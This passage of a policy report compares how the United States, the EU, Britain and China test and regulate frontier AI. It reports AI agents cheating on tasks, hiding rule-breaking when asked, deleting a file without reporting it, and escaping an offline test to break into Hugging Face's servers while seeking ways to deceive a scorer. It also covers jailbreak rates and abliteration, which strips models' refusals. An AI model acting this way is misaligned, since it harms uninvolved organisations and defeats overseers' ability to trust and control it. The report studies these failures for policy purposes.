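CAISI also has a stake in the answer. The Trump administration's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST, its parent agency, describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said they showed that "American AI dominates". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) includes one reaction that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned". CAISI's report covered jailbreaks alongside the price of DeepSeek's models and their repetition of Chinese Communist Party narratives, neither of which has much to do with whether a model is dangerous.

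Even so, the measurements are probably sound. CAISI reported both favourable and unfavourable results for GLM-5.2, a British agency endorsed the Kimi K3 results, and FAR.AI found the same weakness in DeepSeek's models. Any bias is more likely to be in the choice of models and in what officials said about the results.

### What Chinese testers find

Chinese evaluators are a further check because they have no reason to make American models look good. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published results for about 20 models from China and the United States. For each risk, it set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which a developer should suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and some reasoning models crossed the yellow lines for deception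 or for copying themselves. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

On this evidence, the warning signs appeared on both sides. They also depended partly on the kind of model, since the models that crossed the line for deception and self-copying were ones that reason at length before answering. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the laboratory's work in February. It examined cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, in which AI systems improve themselves or other systems without adequate supervision. Most of these are loss-of-control risks, which American tests of Chinese models have largely ignored.

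Since late 2025, Concordia AI has run a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform that covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control for models from China, the United States and Europe. It scores each model separately for capability and safety, then combines the scores into a risk index. A weak model with poor safeguards can therefore rate as less risky than a strong model with better safeguards, which a refusal rate alone would not show.

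American and Chinese testers agree most clearly about DeepSeek. In the spring, Struppek and colleagues found that V4 Pro was weak under attack, and the November assessment by Concordia AI, which is Chinese, found the same weakness in a later version. Anti-Chinese bias is therefore not a plausible explanation for the finding.

American and Chinese testers disagree most about political answers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) faulted DeepSeek's models for echoing four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has mostly tested compliance with Chinese laws and values, so the same answer might pass its test and fail CAISI's. Neither result is much evidence of whether a model would help someone make a weapon. The academy's newer tests of frontier risks should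 be easier to compare with foreign ones.

### Capability matters as much as refusal

A model that agrees to help with an attack is dangerous only if it can help effectively. UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. When asked to write exploits for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code on the target. The best American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

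The testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure what the models could do, but the public gets them with the filters on. The American models are therefore safer as long as their safeguards hold, and more dangerous if someone breaks the safeguards or steals the weights. The difference has probably grown since July. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a new simulated network that had no deliberately planted way in.

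Safeguards rarely hold every time. Gray Swan, an American AI security company, measures how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the rate for requests about biological weapons at 2.9 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would succeed at least once about 77 per cent of the time against the first model and 96 per cent of the time against the second. In practice, attempts are not independent. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also notice a user who keeps trying and close the account, but nobody can do that when the model runs on the attacker's own computers.

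### Open weights

The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, attributes the difference to how much control the developer keeps. The developer of a closed model can see who is using it and for what, and can update, restrict or withdraw it. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control. Abliteration, a common way to alter open-weight models, removes their tendency to refuse requests. The centre found almost no safeguards on models altered this way.

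For open-weight models, then, a refusal rate measures only how hard the model is to misuse through prompts. CAISI acknowledges this in its report on GLM-5.2 and calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Criminals may not even need to alter the model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak, although it did well in CAISI's tests with public jailbreaks.

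Chinese developers have begun to add protections. Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that Z.ai had equipped GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. These protections, like Moonshot's limits on using Kimi for cyberattacks, improve the companies' own services. But screening and monitoring run outside the model, so anyone running a downloaded copy can leave them out, and further training can undo the model's training to reject malicious tasks. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, which may deter a business but is unlikely to deter someone planning a cyberattack.

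Companies in democracies, including Meta, Nvidia, Mistral and OpenAI, also publish model weights, so open release is not in itself evidence against authoritarian government. CAISI's 2025 comparison included one open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, among its four American models. TechRepublic puts the American models' compliance rates under jailbreaks at 5 to 12 per cent, which suggests that a developer can publish a model's weights and still train it to resist ordinary jailbreaks. Open release therefore did not make DeepSeek's poor results inevitable. But anyone can strip the safeguards from gpt-oss too, and no American law stopped OpenAI from publishing it.

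Chinese companies publish the weights of their strongest models more often than American companies do, and their commercial position seems a more likely reason than their form of government. A company that is behind, and that foreign customers may not trust with their data, can win users by letting them run the model themselves. If this is right, an American company in the same position would have the same incentive, and a Chinese company that took the lead would have more reason to keep its weights private. Anthropic has observed that Chinese developers have started to hold back their best models, which fits this explanation.

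Open weights also have safety benefits. CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2, whereas testing a closed model without its filters requires the developer's cooperation. Z.ai argues that open-source maintainers and small security teams should have advanced tools for cyber defence, and that a few companies should not control them. This argument is reasonable for cyber defence, because attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update.

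The dispute over open weights also provides a version of the margin claim that does not depend on anyone's restraint. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capabilities to an American model released six months earlier, and in cyber capabilities to one released four months earlier. After evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, CAISI had put the usual American lead at about eight months. As long as the most capable models are closed, defenders have those months to find and fix software flaws before attackers can download an equally capable model. A larger lead would give defenders more time, even if the leading companies used none of it for safety work.

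This argument depends on how good the leaders' safeguards are, and it requires the leaders to keep their models closed. It would also support a Chinese lead if the Chinese models were closed. In August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with nearly the best cyber skills would significantly increase the threat. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) suggests that such warnings may overstate the danger, citing Kimi K3's failure to achieve the most serious kind of exploit. That was true in July, but open-weight models keep improving.

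### Agents that cheat

Misuse tests show whether a model will obey someone who wants to misuse it. They provide little evidence about loss of control, because a jailbroken model is doing what its user wants, and a model that refuses every request about weapons may still deceive its operators.

An agent hacks its reward when it finds a way to score well without doing the job properly, for example by tampering with the program that grades its work. Gray Swan, which launched its tracker in December 2026, classifies reward hacking under loss of control. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan gives each agent 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

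| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Including Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot | 16.6% to 44.1% |
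| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The tracker includes Chinese open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot, which InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) places among the worst performers alongside Nvidia's. The Chinese models cheated much more than the best American models but less than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models with the highest and lowest cheating rates are both American, and their rates are 62 percentage points apart. Rates among Google's models differ by almost 55 points, so even the company that made a model is a poor guide to how it will behave.

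The estimates are rough. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the order of the top few models could easily be different. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its rankings also depend on which risk is tested. In its test of hidden instructions, Google's newest models were among the strongest, while attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an American model.

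In July 2026, UK AISI found more cheating by leading American models on cybersecurity tasks. The models had to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters, within set rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models broke the rules and that most did not admit it when asked. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent), and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8 per cent. Some models searched the internet for answers, and others attacked systems outside the task. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case.

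*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes agents built on both companies' models taking unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. In one run, the testers had set up the task wrongly, making it impossible. The model kept trying, and wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the testers' institute. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

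In a more serious case the same month, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored the test.

These results both support and weaken the argument for a democratic lead. By December the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, and UK AISI thinks that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not only on how capable it is. That gives some support to keeping careful developers ahead. But a more capable agent is more likely to succeed if it tries to leave its test environment, so the leader is likely to meet the worst failures first. Even a low rate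 of cheating produces many cases when agents do a great deal of work. At 0.8 per cent, a company that ran a million agent tasks a day would have 8,000 cases to catch.

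## What governments require and can stop

If the regime claim is right, democratic governments should be better than authoritarian ones at detecting dangerous models and acting on what they find. The table answers the same five questions about each government, as of December 2026. The number of rules each government has would be a poor test, because some rules are only advice and others concern political content, not dangerous capabilities.

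| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is binding? | State laws on disclosure and incident reports; no federal law on frontier safety | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Only general laws | Registration of public services, labelling, ethics review |
| Which frontier risks do the rules cover? | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in state laws; cyberattacks in federal policy | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation | None specifically, though the state tests for most of them | Mostly political and social content; weapons and loss of control appear in guidance |
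| Who tests models? | Developers, and a federal centre by agreement | Developers; the European Commission may also test | A state institute, by agreement | Developers and regulators before registration; state-backed laboratories |
| Who can stop a release? | The Commerce Department has done so with export controls | The Commission | No body with a specific power | The internet regulator, and in practice the Party leadership |
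| What does the public see? | Safety frameworks and risk summaries; incidents only in aggregate | Summaries of training data; most safety documents stay with the regulator | Selected test results | A list of registered services; few test results |

### Disclosure laws in American states

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so the binding American rules come from California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers both misuse and loss of control. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.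 The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. About every three months, it must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. This is useful because staff may work with a powerful model for months before the public hears of it. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

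New York's RAISE Act copies most of this and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the main differences. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A new office in New York's financial regulator can write further rules, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

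Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer and forbids fees that depend on the audit's result. It also gives auditors the unredacted documents. These terms address several complaints that AI Safety Index reviewers made about outside testers.

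But none of the three laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. Each developer chooses its own danger thresholds, and an auditor in Illinois will mainly check whether the developer kept to them, so a company with a lax framework could pass. The laws also would not have prevented Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from weakening their pause commitments, because a developer may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

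Legislators in California and New York had tried to go further. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the first version of the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal. Voters in two of the most heavily Democratic states therefore have a right to read about a company's precautions, but their governments have no specific power to stop a release when those precautions look inadequate.

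The duty to report incidents is narrow. Under California's law, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer counts only if the model did it to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly offline test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, nobody was hurt, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the incident met the definition of deception. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, so residents will see only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

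The size thresholds also leave a gap. A developer that trains efficiently on fewer chips, as Chinese companies have had to do, may stay below 10²⁶ operations, and a small company with a very capable model may fall below the revenue limit. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and might need to be covered by another law.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

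Federal policy was officially voluntary in mid-2026. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

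Even this order is weaker than an earlier version. Trump withdrew that version amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a report that the original draft asked for access up to 90 days before release. The order's test also covers only cyber skills, so the ability to help design a pathogen or deceive its operators would not make a model qualify.

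Ten days later the Commerce Department forced a frontier model off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected cyber defenders. On 12 June the department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

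Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. If so, switching off Fable 5 removed very little risk. Anthropic had an interest in finding this, but other researchers could repeat the comparison with the same models.

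The Commerce Department let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

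The episode shows that the American government can stop a frontier model within hours and without a new law. It is much weaker evidence that the government oversees such models well. Export controls are designed to keep technology from foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, any American, including a criminal, could have kept using Fable 5. Export controls would also do little against a model that escaped its developer's control inside an American data centre.

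The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it had none. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada had gone to court. The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined the case.

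OpenAI received no letter, but at the government's request it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

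The most encouraging part of this case for the regime claim is how quickly outsiders could dispute the decision. The public knew about the suspension the same day, lawyers published critiques of it within weeks, and the government reversed it after 18 days. This helps to correct a mistaken suspension, but it would have been less welcome if the government had been right that the model was dangerous.

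### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Less than four months earlier, the same government had pressed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions. The company had a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon, which used Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, with no exceptions set by a supplier.

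In February 2026 Pentagon head Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline. If the company refused, he threatened to use a Cold War law to compel it to supply Claude, or to declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary could use for sabotage. The two threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was essential to national defence and the second that it was a danger. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Anthropic sued, with mixed early results.

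The Pentagon had a respectable argument. It said it had no plans for illegal surveillance or for weapons without human involvement, and that Congress and the military's own rules should govern both. An unelected executive who can switch off a weapon system during a war is a real problem for a democracy.

But Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was partly a safety precaution in the narrow sense, since the company argued that current models were too unreliable to choose targets alone. An elected government punished a developer for a precaution and rewarded a competitor that agreed more quickly, whereas the regime claim depends on elected governments pushing developers towards caution. Other companies with government contracts could conclude that they too might be punished for taking precautions.

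The dispute also shows that developers in a democracy have some protection against their government. Anthropic could refuse in public, sue the government and stay in business, and by late April it was helping officials develop the policy behind the June executive order. A Chinese company would find it far harder to refuse its country's armed forces, and China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. The protection in a democracy applies equally whether a company is more careful than the government or more reckless.

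A genuine worry about hacking seems a more likely reason for the June suspension than further punishment, even though the two episodes came so close together. Two weeks later, officials also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, although it had come to terms with the Pentagon. Bad relations may still help to explain why Anthropic received a formal order and OpenAI a request.

### Overriding the states

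While the states were writing their laws, the Trump administration was trying to stop them. An executive order of December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state regulation of AI, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The administration mainly argued that regulation would slow the country in its race with China, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That law covers unfair decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, so the case did not directly threaten the three frontier laws.

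Congress came closer to replacing the state laws. In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. In July the pair introduced the part on audits and transparency as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

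The same week, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and many other organisations asked the Senate for binding standards. They complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models could do. The signatories were campaigning, but California's law had been in force for more than eight months by then, and they clearly did not think its disclosures were enough.

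By December there were three stronger proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

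Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. Six months after an order that said it imposed no mandatory clearance, American practice had come to resemble a licensing system without a statute. A White House group called the SI Force had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, a year before Illinois will require it.

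In December 2026 the strongest American safeguards were still proposals, and the powers in use depended on the judgement of whoever held office. This weakens the argument for a democratic lead, which is about who should be ahead now. Its supporters can fairly say that in democracies alarming events lead to bills, and some bills eventually become laws.

### Europe's law and Europe's developer

The European Union comes closest to what the regime claim describes. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights does not exempt a model from these duties, and they apply to any company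 that offers a model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies.

The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025. It names four risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still meet the law's duties and show how they do so. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

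For the first year the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model or have experts test it, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is a clearer legal power than the one the Commerce Department used against Fable 5, and it does not depend on the user's nationality. In December the power was only four months old, so there was very little record to judge it by.

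Mistral's last place in the AI Safety Index seems to count against the theory that strict democratic rules make developers careful, but timing and confidentiality partly explain it. The index's evidence ended on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could enforce anything, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Code, developers send their frameworks and risk reports to the Commission's AI Office, and need to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. A European company could therefore meet its obligations and still look careless to reviewers who rely on public documents.

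These excuses are only partly convincing. Mistral had also promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and it could have done so without a regulator's permission. The French government had not pressed it to be cautious either. In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in trying to keep binding duties for models like Mistral's out of the AI Act, largely to protect Europe's own developers. A democracy that is behind in AI can be tempted to relax its rules to catch up, much as followers in the race models cut precautions.

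If enforcement works, the practices of Mistral and of the Chinese and American companies that sell in Europe should improve noticeably by late 2027. That would be good evidence that democratic regulation works, but weaker evidence that a democratic lead makes AI safer, because the EU has no company at the front of the field and its leverage comes from its market of 450 million people.

### British tests without a British law

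The United Kingdom has perhaps the best government testers but almost no power to act on their findings. UK AISI, founded in 2023, employs specialists who can match those at the leading companies, and it found the cheating described earlier by all five frontier models. Anthropic says that the institute, the US government and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release. Developers allow this testing by agreement, so they can refuse it or offer too little time, and the institute cannot fine them or delay a launch.

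The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. It won the election, but by December 2026 Britain had no such law. Existing laws cover illegal content online, data protection and national security, but none was written for a model that might escape its developer's control. A British law could matter more than the size of the country's AI industry suggests, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

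The arrangement has worked tolerably so far because the leading developers want the institute's expertise and good opinion. Less careful companies have the least reason to want either. This is a serious weakness in any voluntary system, including the testing that American companies agree to do with CAISI.

### What China regulates

China has more binding AI rules than the United States or Britain, and they took effect earlier. Since August 2023, any company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. In practice this covers every major chatbot. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August.

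Under the technical standard for registration, a company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a second set of questions, and may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a third set that it ought to answer. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators use it to decide which companies may launch a model.

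The 31 risks begin with subversion of state power and other violations of "core socialist values". The rest cover discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. None is specifically about giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading an operator's control. A model can pass by avoiding forbidden answers about topics such as Tiananmen Square and still be easy to jailbreak into helping with an attack, as DeepSeek's models have been. The rules also exempt companies that do not offer a service to the public in China, so they do not clearly cover publishing a model's weights for download abroad.

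Other binding rules affect frontier risk only indirectly. Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, which helps against deception but doesn't address dangerous capabilities. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time and commits the state to better risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it gives frontier developers no specific new duties. A separate rule requires ordinary network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, far faster than California's 15 days, but it covers events such as data breaches and outages.

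Ethics review could become more important in China. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued final measures that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up committees to review AI projects before they begin. The final version dropped a phrase that had required committees only "where conditions permit", according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. No American law requires any approval before an AI project starts. But a committee that a company appoints is unlikely to block the company's most important model, and the supporting standards on how to assess risks had not yet been issued.

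China deals with catastrophic risk mainly through guidance. TC260, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024, a second version in September 2025, and has since published Framework 3.0. The second version discussed loss of control and weapons of mass destruction in some detail. Regulators may later require what these documents recommend, but a company that ignores them breaks no law. AI Safety in China reports that in March 2026 the committee set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who asked it at its first meeting to anticipate frontier risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association represents the country in international discussions of AI safety but has no power to inspect a developer or delay a release.

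China has no general AI law. Three groups of legal scholars have each drafted one, and two of them have recently called for legal duties to deal with extreme risks such as loss of control. The third, at Nanjing University, proposed a 13-page basic law that leaves most details to later regulations. In April, state media published two articles arguing that conditions were "not ripe" for such a law and that it would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. American opponents of regulation make much the same argument.

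Chinese regulators also listen to companies. A draft rule on AI companions would have required a human to take over the conversation if a user seemed suicidal. The final version requires only "necessary intervention measures" and notifying a guardian or emergency contact, though it bans virtual partners for minors.

### Whether Beijing could stop a model more easily

The best argument for Chinese oversight is the state's power, more than its current rules. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial technology company Ant Group from going public two days before what would have been the largest stock market listing in history. The following year, the government limited children to about three hours of online games a week, at great cost to some of the country's biggest companies. If the leadership decided that a model was too dangerous to release, it could stop every Chinese developer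 at once. Unlike the US government, it would not have to interpret an export law broadly, wait for Congress or worry about a customer's lawsuit.

Such power could matter a great deal in an emergency, because democratic procedures take time and a loss of control over AI might leave none. The power would also remove the pressure from domestic rivals. China's sharp reduction in coal mine deaths shows that the state can use this power for safety when safety becomes a priority.

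Chinese officials can also react quickly to a new risk. When OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread rapidly through China in early 2026, a government vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February. The national cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security followed in March, and TC260 soon produced a draft guide to using it safely. But these were only warnings and advice, and people could still use OpenClaw.

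However, Beijing has made companies wait for permission to launch chatbots chiefly to control what the chatbots say, and there is no publicly known case of it stopping a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. It let DeepSeek publish V3.2 and V4 Pro, and Moonshot publish Kimi K3, despite the missing tests and weak safeguards described earlier. It could reasonably have intervened in any of these releases. The leadership may have judged that the models were not yet dangerous enough to stop, and it may act when they are. But it also wants Chinese models to spread around the world, and outsiders can't tell which consideration mattered more.

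No one in China can force the government to explain its decisions, either. A newspaper cannot safely investigate why a regulator allowed a model's release, a court is unlikely to overrule the Party leadership, and a developer would take a serious risk by publishing a rebuttal like the one Anthropic published within hours of the Fable 5 order. The government could also use its power to make a careful company release a model early or give it to the army without restrictions. The Trump administration attempted something close to the second and met open resistance, but in China outsiders might never learn that a company had objected.

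## Whether scrutiny in democracies changes what developers do

Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state who directs Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that AI will bring surprises and mistakes. In *The future of emerging technologies*, a Stanford Engineering podcast interview, she says she "would rather have those mistakes take place in a democracy", where congressional hearings and investigative reporters would expose them. She expects China to hide its mistakes and lie about them, as she says it did with Covid. Her case for a democratic lead does not depend on democracies being more careful.

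In September 2024, Rice also argued that free countries should assess AI's risks openly, according to Cookson, an editor at the Atlantic Council. Funds Society reports that Rice expects surprises because she thinks nobody will ever be able to predict all the problems AI will cause. If she is right, safety depends on how fast a society finds and corrects failures. The leading country also tends to meet new kinds of failure first, so if it is open about its accidents, other countries, including China, can learn from them.

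The comparison with Covid is partly fair. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the new virus, and Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that it spread between people. But most democracies knew this by the end of the month and did little about it until March. Exposing a problem helps only if somebody then acts, which Rice discusses much less.

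She also uses the argument to support light regulation. This is harder to accept, because reporters and legislators can investigate only the failures they hear about, and without disclosure rules each company decides which failures to disclose.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best test so far is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, looking for ways to cheat. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models carrying out an entire break-in of an uninvolved organisation's systems by themselves. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

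The dates below come mainly from Sabin and from Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
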